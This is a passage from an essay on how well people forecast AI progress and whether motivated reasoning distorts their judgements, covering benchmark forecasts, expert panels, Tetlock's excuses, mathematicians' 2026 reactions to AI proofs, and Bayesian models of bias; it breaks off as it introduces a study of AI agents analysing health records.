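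| Question | Latest figure when forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
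| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median benchmark forecasts were too high once, too low twice and almost exactly right twice. A general wish for fast progress wouldn't produce that pattern. The biggest benchmark error was on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some forecasters had argued that AI companies would be reluctant to report their results on it because high scores would bring more scrutiny. This was a reasonable argument that didn't depend on what the forecasters wanted to happen.

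The forecasters' revenue estimate was only about half the real figure, though they were probably more convinced of AI's importance than almost anyone. The error came partly from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only about a fifth of the error. The rest came from expecting revenue to triple when it grew nearly fivefold.

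The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of about three. People who worry about AI may hope that others will start to worry too, or may spend their time among people who already do. Epoch AI suspects that many of the forecasters just picked a round number.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). Knowing when someone expects human-level AI therefore doesn't help much in predicting how accurately they will forecast next year's benchmark scores. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that the benchmarks measure the wrong things.

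The survey also shows that people can predict early dates without hoping for them, because most of these people feared what they were predicting. They may have had other motives, such as wanting a risk they had warned about to be taken seriously. But the people in this survey who expected AI soonest didn't rate it more highly than the evidence supports.

### A prize problem by 2040

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts, including leading AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These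 are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes were announced in 2000.

The experts answered in August and September 2025. A year later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics and said that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and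 that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

The experts had rated the event as more likely than not, but they were surprised by when it happened. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over about 15 years would mean only 6% in the first year, and most experts probably thought later years were more likely. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

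Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself were much further off. In late 2025, the median date among 21 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was December 2059. A mathematician might have wanted a human to solve the problem, but people could have failed to predict the proof without that motive. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the problem.

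Armstrong and Sotala used this problem in 2012 to show why AI is difficult to forecast. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which comes from new ideas. Grind is fairly predictable, but insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a great problem. In 2026, however, the insight came partly from models that had been improving steadily for years, so people who expected only human insight were extrapolating from the wrong trend.

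### Forecasts that keep moving the same way

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on shorter-term questions. In late 2025 they forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 hard problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The score therefore exaggerated a real improvement.

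In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person takes. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. During the survey, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which had already reached the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two.

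The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel's views had changed since the previous summer. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed. The increases were small, and 11% of participants lowered their rating by more than a point.

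Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that people are reacting too slowly. If a forecaster says 40% today but expects to say 50% next year, they should already say more than 40%, so a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and LEAP's panellists have since revised their forecasts in the same direction. These revisions could reflect a run of surprises, since all the forecasts depend on the same technology. They could also reflect dread, a published opinion or an old estimate making people slow to change their forecasts.

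In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts less. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd found that the numbers in his own 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, were also too low.

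People closer to AI had higher expectations and were more accurate. They may have been better informed, but during a boom anyone who always expects rapid progress will look well informed. In the 1960s, the researchers who predicted AI within about 20 years were just as confident, and they were wrong. We would need the same people's forecasts from a period when AI progressed more slowly than they expected to tell knowledge from optimism, and most of these records are too recent for that.

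### Forecasting one's own replacement

One of the panel's questions was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems with a standard that superforecasters set in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028, compared with 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people protected their own profession by underrating machines.

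Superforecasters were right to expect AI to match skilled human forecasters soon. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably done so on this test. Superforecasters had generally expected less of AI than experts did, so their forecast on this question went against both their usual tendency and their apparent interest. They may have known more about the task, or they may have wanted to look impartial about it.

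AI Impacts had suggested another test of wishful thinking, which is whether people who expect AI to do good also expect it sooner. In the panel's 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. Their median dates for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success were 2028, 2030 and 2037 respectively. Hope and early dates go together here, but three groups that differ in knowledge are too few to show that one caused the other. The worried forecasters in the AI Digest survey are a clear exception to this pattern.

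### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them now. In 2025, the nonprofit METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source software they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

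The programmers may have wanted the tools to help, but METR didn't vary what they wanted. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for forecasts, and both groups expected AI to cut the time the tasks took by nearly 40%. These outsiders didn't need to justify how they had spent their own time, yet their estimates were further off than the programmers'. The programmers might also have confused speed with ease, since waiting for a program to write code takes less effort than writing it. The study had only 16 programmers, so the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

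METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. In results published in February 2026, tasks took about 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although both results were also consistent with a small slowdown. Many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the tasks where AI helped most. METR thought the real benefit was likely larger.

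The first trial is good evidence that people can be confidently wrong about their own speed, which is a reason to doubt polls in which staff at AI companies say how much faster they have become. But the 19% slowdown it found is weak evidence about how useful AI is now, and quoting it as if it applied to current tools is the mistake Bowman called underclaiming.

### A million robotaxis

The clearest overestimates have come from people who announced a near date for a finished product. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small number of cars in part of Austin, Texas, and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

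Tesla stood to gain if investors believed the forecast, but Stuart Russell, who was not selling cars, also thought that self-driving cars might take over by 2025. People with no financial stake could overestimate progress too, because a car that handles ordinary streets well can seem nearly finished, although most of the remaining work may be in rare situations that a demonstration never includes.

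AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a list of prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had judged five of them and counted four as wrong:

- that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The fifth, the olympiad gold medal, came true. This is a much worse record than the surveys would suggest, but the site deliberately chooses "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. A list like this also shows enthusiasts' mistakes more easily than sceptics', because a prediction that AI will do something by 2025 can be checked when the year ends, while a prediction that it won't happen "any time soon" has no clear date for checking it.

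The company leaders in Todd's comparison were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too high, as we would expect if commercial interests affected them. But these leaders also see unreleased models, which gives them a good reason to expect more than outsiders do. Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well over the period he studied. That correction would have been far too small for Musk's robotaxi forecast. His deadline for having a million on the road was the end of 2020, about 20 months away, and tripling that time would have moved the deadline only to the spring of 2024.

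## How do experts respond when AI proves them wrong?

Someone whose public forecast has failed can give up the view behind it or explain why the view was still sound. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years studying experts in that position. They forecast politics rather than AI, but similar explanations are common in arguments about AI.

### "I was almost right"

Tetlock's main study included 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he tracked how experts reacted as events confirmed or contradicted their forecasts. He asked them beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if the main rival view was right. Those answers determine how much experts should revise their confidence in their view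 after the outcome is known.

Suppose Tomas is 80% sure, or 4 to 1, that his view of language models is right and Mira's is wrong. He thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will get a perfect score on next year's exam if he is right, and a 50% chance if she is. A perfect score is ten times as likely on her view, so if a model gets one, his odds should drop to 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29%.

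In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that experts who had been wrong revised their beliefs much less than their own answers required. Experts he called hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, made about a fifth of the required change. Foxes, who combine many smaller ideas, made about three-fifths. A hedgehog in Tomas's place would still be about 70% sure of his view, and a fox about 49%.

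Tetlock sorted the experts' reasons for staying put into seven defences. The AI versions in this table are invented.

| Defence | An enthusiast's version | A sceptic's version |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed that companies would keep spending" | "I meant models without extra tools" |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | "Regulators held it up" | "Nobody could have expected so much money" |
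| It almost went my way | "One more funding round would have done it" | "With harder problems it would have missed the medal" |
| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming" | "Progress will still hit a wall" |
| Nobody can predict this sort of thing | "Technology is chaotic" | "Technology is chaotic" |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to prepare too early" | "Better to be too cautious than to feed the hype" |
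| The unlikely thing happened | "I only said 80%" | "I never said zero" |

Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with such defences more than experts whose forecasts had come true, and hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes. Experts who had been right showed little interest in how close they had come to being wrong. Tetlock couldn't assign experts to be hedgehogs or foxes, so something else about them may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

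### When the excuse is true

Any of the seven excuses can be correct. A forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five, so a single miss is little reason for criticism. But the excuses become less plausible as the misses add up. Someone who makes ten unrelated forecasts at 90% should expect to miss one. If their 90% was accurate, they would miss four or more only about once in 80 such sets.

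Many forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong, so the people who made them don't need an excuse. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock et al., 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, and that a forecast which holds "all else equal" can't be fairly tested, because all else is never equal outside a laboratory.

A reasonable test of an excuse is whether the forecaster stated the qualification before the result came in, and whether it rules out any future result. Saying "it will come later" rules out nothing unless the forecaster gives a date, such as 2030. An excuse that fails both tests would have fitted any result. A new qualification that does rule something out is less serious, because nobody can list every condition in advance, and forecasters sometimes learn what the conditions were from the failure. In that case they should be willing to make a new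 forecast that could also fail.

### Ten years, or forty

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped to write some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that in the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

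The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years after the deadline. Simon and Newell had stated their qualification about the rules beforehand, but it doesn't excuse the miss, since computers failed to win the title in time because they didn't play well enough.

Looking back, Simon mostly conceded that his dates were wrong but defended the substance of his predictions. That defence is partly right on chess, because a critic who had said that no machine would ever beat the champion would have been more wrong than he was. But "only the timing was off" is a weak defence unless it comes with a new date. To his credit, Simon did offer one for a much larger claim. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but they still could not in 1985.

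A forecaster whose predictions have twice been too early should explain why. Simon's ten-year forecast for chess took nearly forty years to come true. If his twenty-year forecast for machines able to do any human work were off by the same factor, it would come true around 2045. A correction based on one case is unreliable, but it would at least have been a claim that could be proved wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

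Geoffrey Hinton can fairly say that he allowed ten years for his prediction about radiologists, because he mentioned that figure in 2016, though the ten years end in 2026. His later explanation that he meant only image analysis is harder to accept. It fits what he said about the technology, but his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if reading images is most of their job. He also says he was wrong about the timing but "not the direction", which sets no new date by which to judge the prediction.

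### "That's not thinking"

Sceptics defend their views differently, by changing the meaning of the test instead of the date. In her 1979 history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics answered "that's not thinking". This is the original meaning of "the AI effect", a name Santoro and Monin later borrowed.

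McCorduck was reporting a pattern that people in the field had noticed, and she didn't count cases. Her "chorus" of critics may also have been different people speaking at different times. If one philosopher says in 1960 that checkers takes thought, and another says in 1970 that it doesn't, neither has changed their standard. The charge of changing standards holds only for a critic who accepted the test before the machine passed it.

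In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised that it didn't.

He had evidence, besides the result itself, that chess at that level didn't need general intelligence, although this remark looks like an example of the AI effect. If chess did need it, a machine that played that well should have been good at other things too, and Deep Blue couldn't do anything else. It won by searching through an enormous number of positions, up to about 200 million a second in the version that beat Kasparov in 1997.

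That is an example of a justified revision. An evasive revision relies on a reason that would have applied to any success, such as "it's only following a program". Pointing out that the machine used a different method from ours isn't enough to justify a revision either, for the reason Millière and Rathkopf gave about calculators.

Repeated revisions should lower our confidence in an expert's judgement, even when each one is justified. Suppose a critic names five tasks, one after another, as needing real thought, and each time a machine does one, explains convincingly that it did so without thinking. The critic may be right about all five machines, but is evidently bad at telling which tasks need thought, so a sixth suggestion shouldn't carry much weight. The same goes for an enthusiast who has greeted five systems as the arrival of general intelligence.

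### Changing one's mind in public

Hofstadter's revised view of chess still left his beliefs open to challenge by a machine that really could talk about poetry. When such a machine came, he didn't revise the test again, even though he disliked the conclusion. In a 2023 interview he called it traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing", and he said he feared that AI would soon leave humanity behind.

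Hinton changed his mind the same year. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." People rarely use a comforting argument and admit that it is one, but Hinton did when asked about his life's work, which he partly regretted. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

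In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get As on five of six of his exams before 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A. Some readers suspected that the answers he had posted were in its training data, so he gave it a new exam, and it got another A. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades," he wrote. "GPT-4 is the wolf." He lost the bet and had little room to dispute the result, because he had set the exams, the grade and the deadline himself.

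Bengio described the psychology in the most detail. He admitted that he had looked for ChatGPT's failures, and wrote in his 2023 essay that researchers find it painful to think they may have contributed to something destructive, and that human nature leads people towards "finding comfort in reassuring arguments" instead. He was writing mainly about the dangers of AI, so the essay is better evidence of how researchers avoid worrying than of how they judge what a model can do.

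These accounts show that eminent people can give up long-held views about AI quickly, even when the new view frightens them. They don't show how common that is, because journalists seek out people who have changed their minds rather than people who haven't. All four came to expect more of AI, but others have moved the opposite way. Terry Winograd wrote one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s, but by 1986 he was arguing, in a book with Fernando Flores, that computers built along those lines could not understand language. A person's own report of why they believed something is also weak evidence if Kunda is right that the search for reasons feels like ordinary thinking.

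### A warning in June

The mathematics profession went through this in a few months in 2026. On 2 June, a working group of mathematicians and scholars from other fields published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported it as a warning to governments about what AI could do in mathematics. As a warning of that kind, the declaration was out of date within two months.

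The original is more careful than the headline. Under "Don't believe the hype", the working group told policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It advised policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, before trusting a press release. It didn't name any problem that AI couldn't solve. It also urged mathematicians to keep up with what the tools could do, and noted that the text described the technology as of May 2026.

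The summer's events didn't refute the declaration, partly because advice of this kind is hard to refute. But a minister who took it as a reason to ignore announcements about AI and mathematics would have been badly prepared for what happened in July.

Jim Portegies, who convened the group, made a riskier claim. In Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, he said that AI was very good at solving problems by carrying ideas from one area of mathematics to another, but had much more difficulty developing new theories. Someone could prove him wrong by pointing to a new theory that AI had developed. He also said that AI was even more limited outside mathematics, and he thought companies were exaggerating when they suggested that AGI was just around the corner.

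### What the medallists granted

Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July, days before mathematicians' four-yearly congress in Philadelphia. The conjecture is a long-standing idea about when equations built from polynomials can be run backwards. The counterexample was short enough to fit in a tweet. ChatGPT had just solved two other famous problems. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

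On 8 September, OpenAI announced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog. They objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as a benchmark.

Within a week of a machine matching their most prized skill, the medallists were protesting that the skill wasn't the point, much like McCorduck's chorus. But they were not in denial, because they began by accepting what the machines had done. They wrote that the models' abilities had improved dramatically in a few months and that "they can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

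The experts argued that solving problems is a proxy for understanding, and that mass-produced answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions without writing them up properly or crediting earlier work. An idea becomes part of mathematics, they argued, only after people have discussed it, simplified it and taught it.

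Most of these complaints, such as the fear of a flood of theorems, make sense only if AI is good at mathematics. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that good open problems were being mined like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as what some very distant digit of pi is, but few of them teach anybody anything. He compared the shortage to a country running out of drinking water beside an ocean. Someone who expected AI to stall would have no reason to worry about running out of good problems.

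Other mathematicians were saying the same thing more forcefully. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained why 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president. People often ask whether talk of AI's dangers is just company hype, and Green answered that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves and find it very worrying. The number theorist and geometer Daniel Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that he found it hard to imagine the trend lasting another year, but expected it to.

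Tao changed his mind about how companies were developing AI, but not about whether the models were any good. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had been publicly optimistic for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier. By September he was lamenting companies' race to build powerful systems regardless of their value to society.

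The protest grew sharper after 6 October, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day. A new group, the Association for Human Mathematics, condemned the release and declared that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by a computer scientist who wants the companies held to account, reported that people widely mocked the sentence. The complaint may be a poor argument, but in making it the group accepted that the release contained real work.

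### Were the goalposts moved?

A better criticism of the medallists is that they kept their judgement of AI's capability and changed their values instead. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, makes it in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI. He writes that until recently most mathematicians prized solving problems, the older the better, and that someone who solved a famous hundred-year-old problem could count on publishing in a top journal. It was only after AI had overtaken people at problem solving in some areas that he heard that problems had always been proxies and that what really mattered was building theories, which AI wasn't yet good at. Juhász says that he fears for his own job too.

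The idea that mathematics produces understanding, not just theorems, is much older than September, so the medallists didn't invent it then to save face. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April, opens with a line from the geometer Bill Thurston, who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding, but points out in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The declaration passes the test as a description of what some mathematicians cared about, but does less well as a description of how mathematicians had been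 judging one another.

The other half of the test is what the view rules out from now on. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), by Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, usefully proposes that the profession define a "motivated explanation" and give new ones the kind of academic credit it has given to proofs of open problems. If departments start hiring people for explaining a machine's proof, somebody will have lost out because of the medallists' view, but if they keep hiring people for proving theorems, Juhász will look right.

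Critics of the medallists should also make predictions that can be checked. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote in the other response that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed before, as with computer-assisted proofs, and that they already build on theorems they haven't fully understood. He may be right, but he didn't say when the objections would look wrong or what would show it.

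Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he doesn't fully accept that solving problems is only a tool for understanding. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, others seek understanding to solve problems, and many are somewhere in between. He had described this spectrum about 25 years earlier in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. He didn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He also worried that mathematicians would split into camps, and said he wasn't placing himself in an opposing one.

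Gowers also listed his own interests. He has contacts at OpenAI and gets early and free access to some of its models, but the company has never paid him. He also leads a group in Cambridge that has tried to get computers to prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models now prove theorems without such insights, so the group has lost one of its main reasons for existing. He wrote that they had "had to swallow the bitter lesson" and that, although they had always known it might happen, the speed surprised them. His position resembles that of Tomas, who also had years invested in a rival method. Gowers gave up the claim that his method was needed for proving theorems, but he still holds that understanding how people prove things is worth the effort.

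### Do machines only find counterexamples?

One sceptical claim about the summer's results was specific enough to check, namely that AI may mainly be good at finding counterexamples, single cases that break a general rule. The Jacobian result was a counterexample. A machine can search for one by trying a vast number of cases, much as Deep Blue tried chess positions, while proving that a rule always holds seems to need ideas.

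In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the 372 results in OpenAI's October release and found that only 78 (21%) were counterexamples. They also report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and others had needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematical research.

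The most famous result of the autumn, on the Riemann hypothesis, wasn't a counterexample either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) mentions it alongside dozens of other open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved within a few months. The hypothesis covers infinitely many cases, so checking them one by one could not have proved it.

The claim was wrong, but it was a decent one because it said what AI would not do, and anyone could check by counting. A sceptic who gives it up can still hold Portegies's view that AI struggles to develop new theories. He said that in June, before the results came in, so it isn't an excuse made up to explain them. His view will be proved wrong if an AI produces a theory that mathematicians start to use.

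## Can a motivated judgement be told apart from an honest one, and does the motive discredit it?

Anyone can check Portegies's claim about new theories without knowing what he hopes. Most disputes about what AI can do take longer to settle, and in the meantime people often explain their opponents' views by what those opponents want. The opponent may not have that wish, and even a correct explanation leaves open whether the opponent's claim is true.

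### Two honest readers

Suppose Mira and Tomas care only about the truth. Mira is 90% sure that a new delivery agent is dependable, and Tomas is 10% sure. They agree that a test of the agent has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case its result is correct. Otherwise the test is faulty and passes or fails the agent at random. The agent fails the test.

By Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence, Mira should now give the test only a 44% chance of being sound, while Tomas should give it 88%. Mira must also cut her confidence in the agent from 90% to 50%, so she hasn't explained the failure away, even though she and Tomas both look biased to an onlooker because each judges the test by its result.

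The same evidence can even move honest readers in opposite directions. Suppose a company announces a record score on a benchmark it picked itself. Mira thinks such an announcement is three times as likely if the model is better than if it isn't. Tomas thinks companies do this mostly when a model has little else to recommend it, so he considers the announcement half as likely if the model is better. If both start out 50% confident that the model is better, Mira rises to 75% and Tomas falls to 33%. At least one of them is wrong about how companies behave, but both could reach these conclusions without wishful thinking.

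*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) makes this argument about American opinion on global warming. In one experiment it discusses, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have dismissed the message because it was unwelcome, or because they sincerely distrusted climate scientists. If distrust was the obstacle, the same evidence from a source they trust should help persuade them.

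An honest judgement can still rest on poor evidence. Druckman and McGrath cite studies in which people believed more in climate change on unusually warm days, and in which a conspiracy video swayed liberals and conservatives alike. These people were responding to the weather or the video, whatever their politics.

A little algebra shows how deep the problem goes. In Caplin and Leahy's model, a wish adds a fixed amount to a person's log-odds. Evidence also adds an amount, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. So

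final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence + wish

The translator who dreads losing her job starts at log-odds of about −0.4, or 40%, and her wish lowers that by 0.7 to −1.1, or 25%. A second translator has no such wish but starts at −1.1. If they interpret each piece of news in the same way, their estimates will match after every piece, and nobody could tell from their answers which of them is the wishful thinker.

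The political scientist Andrew Little proves a result of this kind in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. Under a natural way of modelling motives, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" who holds the same beliefs after any evidence. So Tomas's critics can't prove bias from how he reacts to news, nor can his friends clear him by showing that an unbiased person might have reacted the same way.

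### Changing only the wish

The equation also suggests a solution, which is to change only the wish. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two most common experimental designs often fail to do this. In one, people read about identical methods that reach either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they read identical information endorsed by either their own party or its opponents. Both designs change what people have reason to believe as well as what they want.

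This criticism applies to the 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists. Left-leaning reviewers may have preferred the flattering result because they liked it, or because it fitted what they already believed about activists. The criticism also applies if Mira and Tomas are given the figures 98% and 85.8% for a system of the kind Tomas builds. If Tomas quotes the higher figure, he may be favouring his own side, or he may know of good reasons to expect such systems to be dependable.

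Random assignment avoids this, which is why the studies of wheat traders, debaters and forensic experts are such useful evidence. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars of political belief now mostly agree that a test has to manipulate the desire itself, though he argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. This method is limited for AI, because no experimenter can randomly assign someone to spend fifteen years in a rival research programme.

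Another approach is to vary when people acquire the motive. The same evidence supports the same conclusion in any order, so an unbiased person should reach the same belief whether they learn their side before or after reading the facts. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) used this approach in two experiments on real American ballot proposals.

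In one study, participants learned which party's politicians tended to back a proposal. An endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a good reason did, and they found reasons more persuasive when they suited their party. It made no difference whether people saw the endorsement before or after the reasons, which suggests that they were treating it as information, though many earlier researchers would have counted these results as motivated reasoning.

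In the other experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the facts, those assigned to argue for the proposal were about 7% likelier to back it than those assigned to argue against it. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. The increase came from reading the same facts with an argument to prepare. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than party loyalty alone.

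The philosopher Daniel Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, accepts that differences in information and trust could explain much of the usual evidence. He still thinks that motives explain more, because loyalty to a party makes people want to advocate for it. Little and Nunnari's results support the part about advocacy, but their participants showed no sign of becoming advocates just because a party had taken a side. By analogy, an AI company's spokesperson may be at more risk of bias than an employee with the same shares who never has to defend the product.

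### The same choice in reverse

Neutral labels can also show whether the subject of a question affects people's answers. In the German experiment with the tables, people's opinions of AI affected their answers only when the labels mentioned AI. But this comparison can't show whether those answers reflected what people wanted to be true or what they expected.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested four AI agents, programs that can analyse data and write code by themselves. Each received 20,000 made-up health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or just "X". Beforehand, all four agents had rated alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely.

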